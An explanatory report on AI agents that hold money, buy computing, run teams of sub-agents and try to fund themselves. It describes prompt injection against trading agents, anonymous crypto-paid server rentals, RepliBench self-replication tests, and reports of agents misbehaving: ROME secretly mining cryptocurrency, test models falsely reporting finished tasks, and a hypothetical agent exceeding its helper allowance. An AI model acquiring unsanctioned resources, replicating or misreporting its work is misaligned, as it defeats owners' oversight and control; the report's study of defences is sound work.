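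The agent Lobstar Wilde lost its coins by mistake. The software developer Nik Pash created it in February 2026, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to become a millionaire. Strangers then launched a coin named after it and gave it 5% of the supply. When an X user asked for money for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent tried to send about $300 worth of these coins but sent all it had, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Other accounts give smaller intended sums.

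Pash traced the mistake to a crash. After restarting, the agent still had its notes and its habit of giving money away, but not its memory of already owning about 52 million coins. It bought a small amount for the gift, checked its balance and treated the whole balance as the new purchase. This explanation is more convincing than another theory ChainCatcher reports, that the agent meant to send 52,439 coins and misplaced the decimal point. That error would have matched the agent's entire holding only by coincidence.

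The coins were worth about $441,000 at the market price, but the recipient sold them for only about $40,000. New coins often trade through a smart contract that holds both the coin and money. Suppose the contract held 5 million coins and $42,000, which gives a price of 0.84 cents per coin. Another 52.4 million coins would be worth $440,000 at that price, but no seller could take out more than the $42,000 in the contract. Under the usual rule, the number of coins in the contract multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant, so selling all 52.4 million would bring in about $38,000.

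The mistake also brought the agent publicity. Trading in its coin surged, the agent earned more fees, and its wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. As with Truth Terminal, its balance grew more from attention than from any investment decision.

### Protecting an agent that holds funds

Mao and colleagues divide the risks into five groups: corrupted decisions, unauthorised transactions, misplaced trust between agents, market manipulation and breaches of regulation. They describe prompt injection as the most direct threat to an agent's decisions. A trading agent has to read news, social media posts and messages from other agents, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them. Attackers can also plant instructions on the blockchain, because anyone can create a coin and put them in its name or description.

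An attacker can profit without receiving any money from the agent. If the attacker buys a little-traded coin and then tricks many agents into buying it, the price rises and the attacker can sell at a profit. Each purchase might be within the agent's spending limit. The rush into FEET shows how quickly agents that share a model can buy the same coin, though there is no evidence that anyone tricked them.

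Some attacks don't interfere with the model's reasoning. A compromised tool can change the recipient's address after the model has made a sensible decision. In a "sandwich" attack, a trader sees the agent's pending purchase, buys the same coin first to push up the price, and sells once the agent has bought at the higher price. The agent can limit this loss by setting a maximum price, above which the contract cancels the trade. It can also send the transaction privately, which Mao and colleagues estimate adds a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds.

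Filtering what the agent reads takes fewer resources than other defences against prompt injection, but a strict filter might remove real news of a market crash. Developers can also train or instruct a model to give its owner's rules priority over anything it reads. A second model can check the first one's decisions, although the same attack may work on both.

Mao and colleagues think the most robust single defence is a separate check of each proposed transaction against fixed rules. Such a check could have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer, because it was more than a thousand times the intended amount. It could also have stopped Freysa from paying, however the model interpreted its functions. The check would have helped AIXBT only if the intruder couldn't change it from the dashboard.

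Allen and colleagues also argue that protections inside the model will be inadequate as agents gain more autonomy and access. However, there is little evidence of how many attacks each defence would stop in practice. Mao and colleagues compare defences mainly by what they cover and the resources they need to run, and they call for better tests with transactions that cannot be reversed.

Tighter checks also slow trading. An agent that adjusts a portfolio once a week can wait an hour for a person to approve a large transfer, but one that trades every five minutes would miss most of its trades if it had to wait that long. Its owner has to accept either looser checks or smaller sums.

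## Can agents obtain their own computing?

An agent needs a server to run on and a model to call. By late 2026 it could buy both without a person filling in a form, though usually by relying on somebody else's identity. It can use a person's existing cloud account, have a provider open a new account for a person whom another company vouches for, or rent from a seller that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't ask for a name.

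| Route | Whom the provider treats as its customer | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing account | The person or company that opened it | An access key or permission from the account holder |
| New account for a known person | The person another company vouches for | That person's sign-in, payment method and acceptance of terms |
| Rental for cryptocurrency | Whoever controls the wallet | A funded wallet and sometimes an email address |

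### Using an account that already exists

Cloud companies rent out servers through programming interfaces, so any program with the right access key can rent one. If a company gives its agent a key to its Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, the agent can rent servers within the limits the company and AWS have set. AWS doesn't need to know that an agent made the request, because the company opened the account and pays the bill.

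Opening a cloud account is harder for an agent than using one. In May 2026, InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* reported that AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud all required a person to create the account and manage its credentials.

An agent can also misuse computers it already has access to. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, the Alibaba-linked agent ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during its own training, without any instruction to do so.

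### Opening an account for a known person

On April 30, 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts websites and programs, and the payment company Stripe launched a protocol that removes most of the sign-up process. It works through Stripe Projects, a tool that programmers run by typing commands. A person installs the tool, signs in to a Stripe account and starts a project.

Suppose the person then tells a coding agent to build a website about rainfall in Kenya and publish it at a new web address. Cloudflare (2026) describes the process that follows:

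1. The agent requests a catalogue of services and picks the ones it needs, such as hosting and a domain name.
2. The agent runs a command to add a service. Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the identity of the person who signed in.
3. If the person's email address already belongs to a Cloudflare account, the person has to approve the agent's access on a permission screen. Otherwise, Cloudflare creates an account automatically.
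4. Cloudflare sends access credentials to Stripe's tool, which stores them and lets the agent use them.
5. For a paid service, Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, a code that lets Cloudflare charge the person's card. The agent never sees the card number.
6. The agent registers the domain and publishes the site.

If the Stripe account has no payment method, the agent has to stop and ask the person to add one. The person must also accept Cloudflare's terms of service. InfoQ also counts deciding to merge the agent's code into the finished program as a human step.

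In its documentation, Stripe recommends that the user sign in, link providers and add a card before the agent starts work, so that no browser window interrupts the agent later. Stripe also instructs agents not to tell users to sign up manually for any service in the catalogue.

Stripe may vouch for a person without having checked their identity documents. In its developer terms, Stripe (2026) reserves the right to verify a user's identity but doesn't promise to do so every time. It bars people under government sanctions and requires users to act as businesses or professionals, not consumers. A provider may receive the user's name, email address, Stripe account number and payment token, so it can know much more about its customer than an x402 seller, which sees only a wallet address and a signature.

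### What the person agrees to pay for

Stripe's terms make a user of Stripe Projects responsible for everything the agent buys, including purchases that the user never authorised, that went beyond the agent's instructions or that resulted from a model's hallucination. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. The user's contract for each service is with its provider, so disputes about the service go to the provider.

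The user may not see every provider's terms. Stripe documents an option that accepts them without showing a prompt, and agents run the same commands as people. Stripe's terms treat deciding to add a service as accepting the provider's terms, so the user can be bound by a contract that only the agent has processed.

The main financial protection is a spending cap, which Stripe sets at $100 a month by default. The cap applies to each provider separately. Stripe's documentation listed 66 providers in late 2026, so an agent that used all of them could in theory spend $6,600 a month without exceeding the default caps. To limit total spending to $100, a user has to set smaller caps for individual providers that add up to that amount.

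The cap works well against runaway bills. The developer Patrick Hughes, quoted by InfoQ, describes an agent that keeps retrying a failed request overnight and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill. If one provider made all the charges, the default cap would stop them at $100.

But a spending cap doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing. In Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for the domain superseal.club and the agent registered superseal.cc, as a commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out. A domain usually costs far less than $100, and the buyer generally can't return it.

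### Which providers have joined

When Stripe opened Projects to everyone in spring 2026, it had 32 providers, including the hosting company Vercel and the database company Supabase. By June there were 49, according to Banna in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. The new providers included the website builder Wix and the database company ClickHouse.

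The later list of 66 covers nearly everything an online business needs. Netlify, Railway and Render offer hosting, while E2B and Daytona rent out sandboxes, which are isolated machines for running code. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' AI models. AgentMail provides email, and Twilio provides phone and messaging services. An agent can therefore obtain a server, a model and a way to contact customers through one Stripe account. The list still doesn't include AWS, Azure or Google Cloud.

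Banna, who leads the product at Stripe, reports that agents make 70% of the requests for Stripe's resources through its command-line tool. This suggests that many programmers have handed such work to agents, but the figure doesn't measure how many cloud accounts agents have opened.

Other companies can take Stripe's place in the protocol if their users are signed in. In *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, Stripe advises these companies not to let a coding agent call the account-opening interface directly. The company's own server should first check that the user is allowed to act for the account.

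### Accounts that a person claims later

Cloudflare went further in June 2026 and let agents start without an account. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that an agent can publish a program to a temporary account and keep revising it. The agent also receives a link that its user can use to claim the account. Cloudflare deletes the account if nobody claims it within 60 minutes.

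For those 60 minutes, Cloudflare provides computing without knowing who the customer is. Such an account is useful for testing a program, but the time limit makes it poorly suited to keeping an agent online. Pulumi, which makes software for managing cloud servers, describes a similar arrangement in *Agent accounts*. When its tool detects that an agent is running it without credentials, it creates a free temporary account that a person can claim later.

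The software company WorkOS has published an open protocol, auth.md, for services that want to accept agents without joining a catalogue. As WorkOS describes it, a service posts registration instructions in a text file on its website, and an agent follows them on its user's behalf.

### Renting servers and models with stablecoins

Several small companies sell computing to anyone with a funded wallet. *AgentMetal*, *EQVPS* and *vpsagent.fly.dev* rent out servers, and Compute Lease's *Per-second VM leases, paid for by the agent* describes a service that does the same. Venice sells calls to AI models.

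| Seller | What it offers | What it requires from the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentMetal* | Linux servers, ready in under a minute | USDC or a card; an emailed code for some controls |
| *EQVPS* | Servers from $3 a month; sandboxes billed by the second | A prepaid cryptocurrency balance; an emailed code for a $1 trial credit |
| *vpsagent.fly.dev* | Sandboxes for $0.50 to $5; servers for $9.99 to $359.99 | USDC |
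| Compute Lease | Servers billed by the second | Stablecoin, paid through MPP |
| Venice | AI model calls | A wallet signature and a prepaid USDC balance |

None of these sellers describes asking for identity documents as part of a purchase. AgentMetal buyers need an account key to restart or delete a server, or to run commands on it through the company's own tools. AgentMetal issues the key after emailing the buyer a code, but an email address doesn't establish who the buyer is.

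Two of the sellers try to protect agents from paying for a server that never arrives. On vpsagent.fly.dev, the USDC payment settles only once the server is running and reachable. Compute Lease charges gradually while the server runs and refunds any unused money when the agent releases the server.

With Venice, an agent prepays by adding USDC to a balance on the Base or Solana blockchain. The agent signs a new message for each request, and Venice deducts the price of the answer from the balance. Venice accepts each message only once and only within five minutes. The signature replaces an account and password. An agent can lose money by sending USDC straight to Venice's address instead of using the top-up procedure, because Venice doesn't credit such transfers.

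A server and a model rented this way are enough to run an agent's loop, but the server can't run a leading model itself. The largest server on the vpsagent.fly.dev list has 16 gigabytes of memory and the largest at EQVPS has 80, while the strongest models with public weights (the numbers that make up a model) need hundreds of gigabytes on specialised chips. An agent on one of these servers would depend on Venice or another company to keep answering its requests.

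The sellers depend on other companies too. Compute Lease rents out machines that belong to Hetzner, a German hosting company. Hetzner presumably knows who Compute Lease is, even if Compute Lease doesn't know who owns the agent. If someone complains about a server, Hetzner can shut it down or close Compute Lease's account.

This evidence consists of product descriptions, and some of the products are very new. Compute Lease is a preview, and AgentMetal's documentation describes software tests but no real rentals. Such services can also disappear quickly. In December 2024, OpenRouter's *Crypto Payments API* (2024) introduced a way for software to buy model calls with cryptocurrency and invited developers to make an agent that could "fund its own intelligence". Coinbase has since withdrawn the technology behind it, so OpenRouter removed the feature and now sends buyers to a web page.

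Paying in cryptocurrency is also not necessarily anonymous. Cloudflare's *Stablecoin payments* explains how customers can pay for the company's services in USDC, but a customer who pays for a subscription this way still has a Cloudflare account.

### What happened in tests without a person's identity

In April 2025, before most of these services existed, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues). *RepliBench* tested whether agents could copy themselves across the internet without human help. It divided this into four abilities: obtaining money and computing, obtaining the model's weights, copying the model onto new machines and staying there. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families.

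The most relevant tasks involve obtaining resources. In one, the agent had to sign up for an AWS account and confirm an email address and phone number. Others involved creating a bitcoin wallet and sending a payment, renting a suitable server, persuading people to give the agent money, and passing a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

The models did well with clear interfaces. According to AISI's *RepliBench*, a summary of the study, they could navigate cloud providers' websites, start servers of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading people to give money, but all of them failed the know-your-customer (KYC) identity check.

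The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of 20 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. But this score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>). Allowing ten attempts may be reasonable for starting a server, since an agent can try again. It is less realistic for a sign-up, because a provider may block the tenth application after nine failures.

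The researchers ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where they could. They simulated the emails and text messages for the AWS sign-up and the people who gave money, and the KYC check was a simple imitation of a real one. A real cloud provider can decline a suspicious card or close an account days after it opens. The scores therefore don't measure how long an agent would keep a server obtained this way.

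The scores could understate what the models were able to do, because some of the failures may not reflect a lack of skill. AISI found that models sometimes identified the task as a simulation and refused to continue, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or reported that they had finished when they had done nothing. An agent that refuses in a test might behave differently elsewhere.

### Progress since RepliBench

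AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. The models were best at obtaining money and computing, but they still struggled to copy a model onto new machines and keep access to those machines.

The tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and AISI judged that models at that time were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Self-replication also requires several steps to work in sequence. If an agent had one attempt at each of four steps, with a 60% chance of success at each, it would complete all four 13% of the time.

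None of the titles of AISI's blog posts up to October 26, 2026 mentions a newer RepliBench score, but the institute's other tests suggest that the 2025 figures are well out of date. In one 2026 post, it reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. In another, it found that models solve harder tasks when allowed more computing during a test, so a test with a tight limit understates their ability. These results measure general technical skill, not whether an agent can open an account or pass an identity check.

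The KYC result is the one most likely to mislead a reader today. The models of 2025 could not pass the check, but AISI expected later models to do substantially better. More importantly, the task was about access to banks and similar services, and an agent may not need to pass such a check to obtain a server. A person supplies the identity for Stripe Projects, and an agent can buy from a seller such as EQVPS with money in a wallet and no identity.

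### Deciding what a new server may do

Spending limits don't restrict what an agent can do with a server it has bought. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated server that can only read data. The payment is correct, but the server the provider delivers comes with an administrator's credentials and can send data to the outside world, so the agent stays within its budget while gaining powers its owner never meant to give it.

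In another example, the owner allows the agent one helper, but the agent signs up for four free ones under different names. A budget monitor does not flag these purchases because each costs $0. In a third example, the agent returns a purchase for a refund, but the credential that came with it still works.

Better payment records can't fully solve this problem. Suppose two orders produce identical records, but one delivers a restricted server and the other an unrestricted one. A monitor that checks only the records must treat both orders the same way, so it will either allow the dangerous server or block the safe one. Zhu and Wang prove a formal version of this argument. Their conclusion also applies to AP2's mandates, unless the mandate and the delivery record contain enough detail about what the server can do.

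Large cloud companies already handle part of this. AWS, for example, separates permission to start a server from permission to give that server a particular set of powers. Zhu and Wang propose a general system that stands between the agent and every provider:

1. The agent proposes an acquisition, and the system checks it against the owner's rules.
2. The system sets aside the money or other resources needed.
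3. The system places the order.
4. When the provider delivers, the system holds the new credentials in quarantine, where the agent can't use them.
5. The system checks with the provider what the new resource can actually do.
6. The system activates the resource only if its powers, combined with everything else the agent holds, stay within the owner's rules.

The sixth step matters because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An owner might let an agent read confidential files or publish to the web, but not both, since an agent with both could leak the files. Even after activation, the agent never receives the real credentials. It sends each request through the system, which checks the request again before passing it on.

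Zhu and Wang's software accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. When the researchers connected it to Docker, a program that runs other software in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised attempt to start a container. They wrote the cases themselves and ran them locally, so the results show that the software follows its rules, but not how often real providers deliver servers with excessive powers or whether providers would supply the information the system needs.

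Stripe Projects gives agents more direct access than this design would. Stripe keeps an encrypted copy of each credential, but it also writes the credentials in readable form to a file on the user's computer, where a coding agent often works with the user's permissions. Stripe instructs agents never to display the file's contents, but a prompt injection might lead an agent to ignore that instruction. Provider accounts also stay linked until the user removes them, so an agent's access can outlast its task. However, according to Banna, agents work by default in a separate development environment with no access to the systems that customers use, which limits the potential damage.

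Zhu and Wang's guarantees hold only if every acquisition goes through their system. A company can arrange this when it controls all of an agent's credentials and network connections. If the agent has its own wallet key and open internet access, it can rent a server directly from a seller that accepts USDC, and the system will have no record of the server.

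## Can agents set up and direct other agents?

An agent that can pay for model calls can also start other agents, because a sub-agent is little more than another loop of model calls with its own instructions. In 2026, teams of dozens of agents wrote two very large computer-checked proofs, each in less than a month. Each team worked for a single company, towards a goal that people had set. There is much less evidence of agents hiring other people's agents or managing a team's money.

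### How a lead agent delegates

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out who sells daily rainfall records in ten African countries, and at what price. The agent could research the countries one after another. If its software lets it start sub-agents, it can lead a team instead:

1. The lead agent splits the goal into ten parts, one for each country.
2. For each part, it calls a tool that starts a sub-agent. The call includes written instructions, a list of permitted tools (perhaps web search but no payments) and a limit on how much text the sub-agent may process.
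3. The ten sub-agents work at the same time, each in its own loop.
4. Each sub-agent sends back a short report.
5. The lead agent compares the reports, asks for missing details and merges the answers into one list.

Each sub-agent has its own context window, the text a model can take in at once. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic describes the benefit as compression, because the sub-agents read widely and the lead agent has to read only what they pass on.

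However, the lead doesn't receive any information that a sub-agent leaves out of its report. If the sub-agent for Kenya gives a price of $12 but doesn't mention that two years of records are missing, the lead will list the dataset as a bargain even though it is incomplete.

Poor instructions also cause problems. Anthropic built a team of this kind for its research feature and explained the design in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). According to *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, t3n's German report on the system, sub-agents without clear goals and limits repeated one another's work or got lost in details. An unclear tool description could also lead an agent to take the wrong approach. Anthropic had another agent test and rewrite these descriptions, which made tool use 40% more efficient.

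*Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool in which a lead agent delegates to teammates that also coordinate directly with each other.

### What ten agents cost

Model providers charge by the token, and they charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*.

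Suppose each country in the rainfall search requires reading 40,000 tokens of web pages and writing 4,000 tokens of searches and notes. In a team, each sub-agent also reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and writes a 1,000-token report. The lead reads the ten reports and writes 10,000 tokens of plans, instructions and results.

| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, ten countries | 400,000 | 40,000 | $4.80 |
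| Ten sub-agents | 450,000 | 50,000 | $5.60 |
| Their lead agent | 10,000 | 10,000 | $0.48 |
| Whole team | 460,000 | 60,000 | $6.08 |

The team costs 27% more, but it could finish much sooner because the sub-agents work in parallel.

This calculation counts each page once, but a model normally rereads its history at every step. If the single agent kept all its pages and reread the earlier ones just once for each new country, it would read another 1.8 million tokens, costing $14.40 at full price. Caching, which stores text the model has already processed, avoids much of that cost. Without caching, the team could be cheaper.

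Costs rise fastest when a team does more work than one agent would have done. If each sub-agent did as much work on its one country as the single agent did on all ten, the sub-agents would cost about $48. Anthropic's research system worked more like this in 2025, using about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic concluded that such a team makes sense only for valuable tasks.

An operator can save money by running sub-agents on a cheaper model. Anthropic tested this with Fable 5 directing sub-agents that ran on the smaller Sonnet 5. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, this combination reached 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone at 46% of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. For programming, Anthropic instead had Sonnet 5 do the work and ask Fable 5 for advice about once per task, which reached 92% of Fable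 5's performance at 63% of the cost.

### When a team does better than one agent

According to t3n, Anthropic's team of research agents also did better work than a single agent using the same top model, outperforming it by more than 90% in internal tests in 2025. But Anthropic attributed most of the gain to the amount of computing the team used. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed much of the gap, so the result doesn't establish that dividing the work helped.

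Teams gain most when the parts of a task don't depend on one another, as with the ten countries. If a job takes one agent ten hours, two of them on steps that must happen in order, ten agents could share the other eight hours of work and finish in 2.8 hours. Even a thousand agents would need more than two hours. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its research design was poorly suited to tasks in which every step depends on the others, and gave programming as a common example.

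Experiments with large programming projects have had mixed results. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that an early version of its system for long projects did more work but its results "weren't much better". The agents couldn't communicate with each other or comment on the project as a whole. Cursor then built a new system for teams of agents, because a single agent would have taken far too long to write a complete browser engine.

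In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes a more successful project, in which he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked without active human intervention and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The project took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), and cost $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions, or about $10 per session. Programming can therefore suit a team of agents if the project has separable parts and a clear test of whether they work together.

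The compiler project did not test a single agent with the same budget for comparison. In another February 2026 article, *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots and start managing them*, Ars Technica reported that no independent evaluation had confirmed the advantages of the new team products. Models have improved considerably since then, but the favourable figures above still come from companies that benefit when customers run more agents.

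### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Before a computer can check the proof, somebody has to rewrite it in a language such as Lean and include every small step that a mathematician would skip. A group at Imperial College London has funding until 2029 for the first phase of this work, which aims to cover only part of the proof.

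Dozens of Claude agents completed the whole Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem between August 7 and August 17, 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, which would cost $240,000 at Fable 5.2's price, not including the tokens they read.

People supplied very little of the mathematics. A small team at Anthropic launched the run and wrote a one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who began the project, occasionally set priorities with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents chose the intermediate theorems, checked one another's statements and wrote the proofs.

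But people had already fixed an important problem with how the agents worked together. Anthropic reports that in earlier attempts the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia had designed.

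Prove2Me keeps a public plan of the proof outside any agent's memory. Each theorem has its own card, and links show which other theorems its proof relies on. An agent can look up an unproved theorem, prove it assuming the theorems it relies on are true, and post the result. Another agent can prove those other theorems at the same time. Each card also has a plain-language description, so agents can search for existing results.

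The plan prevented the loss of information better than it prevented duplication. According to an assessment that Anthropic asked Claude to write after the run, about a fifth of all lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and more than 300 files restated the same basic lemma. The agents had proved each card in isolation, which let them work in parallel but gave them little reason to share code. The proof files also take a lot of work to maintain. After an update to Lean and its main library, 5,672 of them, or 19%, needed individual repairs.

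Errors can also add up across a team. If each of ten sub-agents has a 95% chance of getting its part right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. A reviewer that finds and fixes four out of five mistakes would raise this to about 90%.

Reviewers on the Fermat project usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma. Before anyone started on a proof, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about. Lean would have rejected a false proof anyway, so these reviews mainly saved time and tokens.

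Agents were much less reliable at predicting how long the work would take. One agent took two hours and 16 minutes for a step that another had estimated would take weeks. Conversely, an agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, although its proof depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. A lead agent that set budgets from such estimates would give some sub-agents far too much and others far too little.

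### Larger proofs and larger teams

In October 2026, Axiom Math finished an even longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, with a team of similar size. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its engineers and mathematicians directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

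Axiom then used agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry with about 7,500 pages. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the company's November 4 announcement, puts the result at about 16 million lines. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom told Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, that the staff imposed a partial hierarchy but didn't dictate what every agent did. The agents found their own tasks and identified work they could do in parallel. At first, one of the company's Lean experts taught them what good formal mathematics looks like.

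Teams of agents have since grown much larger. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. That speed-up can't all be due to the extra agents, because the two teams used different models. Another Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days. The system starts on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and network drivers.

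All of these projects had unusually good tests. Lean accepts or rejects each proof, and an operating system either starts or doesn't. Most business decisions have no such test. The managing agent in Project Vend, for instance, had no program that could check whether a refund was a good idea.

### Agents that hire one another

The agents in each of these teams had the same employer, so they didn't need to negotiate with or pay each other. An agent might also hire another company's agent, or give its sub-agents their own money.

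| Structure | Who controls the agents | Where the money comes from | What the structure requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents in one account | One operator | The operator's account | Clear instructions and shared records |
| Agents of different owners | A separate operator for each | The operator of the hiring agent | Ways to find, judge and pay a stranger's agent |
| Agents with separate wallets | One operator or several | A balance for each agent | A rule for dividing and returning funds |

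Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in 2025, helps agents find and instruct agents that belong to other owners. An agent publishes a file, called an agent card, that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task in a standard format, follow its progress and receive the result. A2A doesn't move money, so an agent would need x402 or another payment system to pay another for its work.

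ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum, is meant to help agents decide whether to trust each other. It defines three public registries: one gives each agent an identity, one records customer feedback, and one records third-party checks of the agent's work. A company's agent could look up how earlier customers rated a rainfall analyst's agent before hiring it.

Gong imagines a financial agent that buys market data from one agent and transaction analysis from another, then pays a third service to execute a trade. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the agent spends making sure it can trust these services, as well as on their prices. An agent that saves 20 cents by hiring a specialist loses money if it then spends 50 cents checking the answer.

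*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes using a smart contract to check the work. The hiring agent deposits the payment, the hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the contract releases the money. This could work for a calculation whose result software can verify, but not for the list of sellers of rainfall data, because no such proof can show that the sub-agent found the best ones.

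For work that software can't verify, the buyer has to rely more on reputation. Xu suggests that agents stake their reputation when they take on obligations, so that cheating damages their future business. But an agent whose reputation is worth $50 in future profits could still gain by taking $500 and delivering nothing. It can then create a new address and start again. Operators can also buy services from themselves and leave good reviews, much as some wallets paid themselves through x402.

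There is little sign so far of a large market in which agents hire one another. Hodge found that most x402 participants don't declare their wallets, so registries such as ERC-8004's don't cover most of the market. The total claimed for payments between agents on the Virtuals platform is unaudited. Gong writes that the new protocols don't yet form a coherent financial architecture and expects most early experiments to happen in decentralised finance.

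Agents on separate accounts can cooperate without paying each other. Anthropic researchers used Prove2Me to connect agents on three personal Claude subscriptions. In three days, the agents formalised Vinogradov's three-primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to open this to the general public, so that people who don't know the proof language Lean could contribute their agents' work to a shared proof. Lean makes this much easier because a program can check each proof, so contributors don't need a good reputation.

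### A wallet for each agent

Separate wallets can limit losses even when one company owns the whole team. Suppose a lead agent has $100 and ten sub-agents. If they all spend from one wallet, a dishonest seller that tricks one sub-agent could take the full $100. If the lead puts $10 in a separate wallet for each sub-agent, the seller could take only $10.

This also means the team can't spend more than $100 in total, because a sub-agent that starts its own helpers has to pay them from its $10. A spending cap on each agent doesn't guarantee a total limit when the agents draw on a shared account, because each new helper may get a new cap.

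The disadvantage is that money can end up in the wrong wallet. The sub-agent for Kenya can't buy the $12 dataset with $10, even if the other nine have spent nothing. It has to ask the lead for $2 more, and the lead has to decide whether the request is reasonable, since a malicious web page may have prompted it. When the work is finished, someone also has to collect the unspent balances, and the team can't recover money from a wallet if it has lost the key.

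Automaton, an agent designed to earn its own running costs, can already start copies of itself and fund them. A separate wallet doesn't make a sub-agent independent, because anyone else with the wallet's key can take the money back, and whoever pays for the sub-agent's model calls can shut it down by stopping payment.

### Running for weeks without human repair

None of these teams has been shown to manage roles, budgets and records for weeks without people stepping in. Carlini's 16 agents came closest in duration, working for two weeks without active human intervention, but their task was to write a compiler, and Anthropic paid for the work.

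The Fermat agents included provers and reviewers, and they kept detailed shared records for 11 days. But they divided up theorems rather than money, and Peng sometimes changed their priorities. The run also began after people had replaced the system that failed in earlier attempts. Axiom's project lasted more than twice as long, and staff directed its agents. Project Vend ran for months and handled real money, but people approved its purchases and rescued it from bad deals.

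A long-running team of agents also has to recover from ordinary faults. Anthropic found that a small error could throw an agent in its research system completely off course, so its engineers added ways to resume interrupted work. They also kept checking results by hand because automatic tests missed some mistakes. A business run by agents would need to recover in the same way after a failed payment or an incorrect balance. It also couldn't use the proof checker Lean to determine whether an invoice is genuine.

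## Has any agent paid its own way?

There is no published record of an agent that has paid for its own model calls and servers for months by selling goods or services. A few famous agents have received far more money than they needed to run, but it came from gifts and token speculation. The best-known attempt at a self-funding agent is Automaton, which developer Sigil Wen released as open-source software in February 2026.

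### What Automaton's code permits

The documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton* describes how a new agent starts:

1. A person downloads the code and runs it, and the software creates an Ethereum wallet.
2. The software signs a message with the wallet's key to get an access code for Conway Cloud, a service from Wen's company. Conway Cloud sells servers, domain names and calls to AI models, and accepts stablecoins.
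3. The person gives the agent a name and its first instructions, called a genesis prompt, and enters a wallet address for the agent's creator.
4. The agent begins its loop. On each turn, the model reads its remaining balance along with its instructions and history.

The software also includes a command that lets the creator send the agent money. A scheduled program checks the balance even while the model is idle, and the agent cuts its spending as the balance falls.

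| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and runs its scheduled checks often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops less important tasks |
| Critical | Makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

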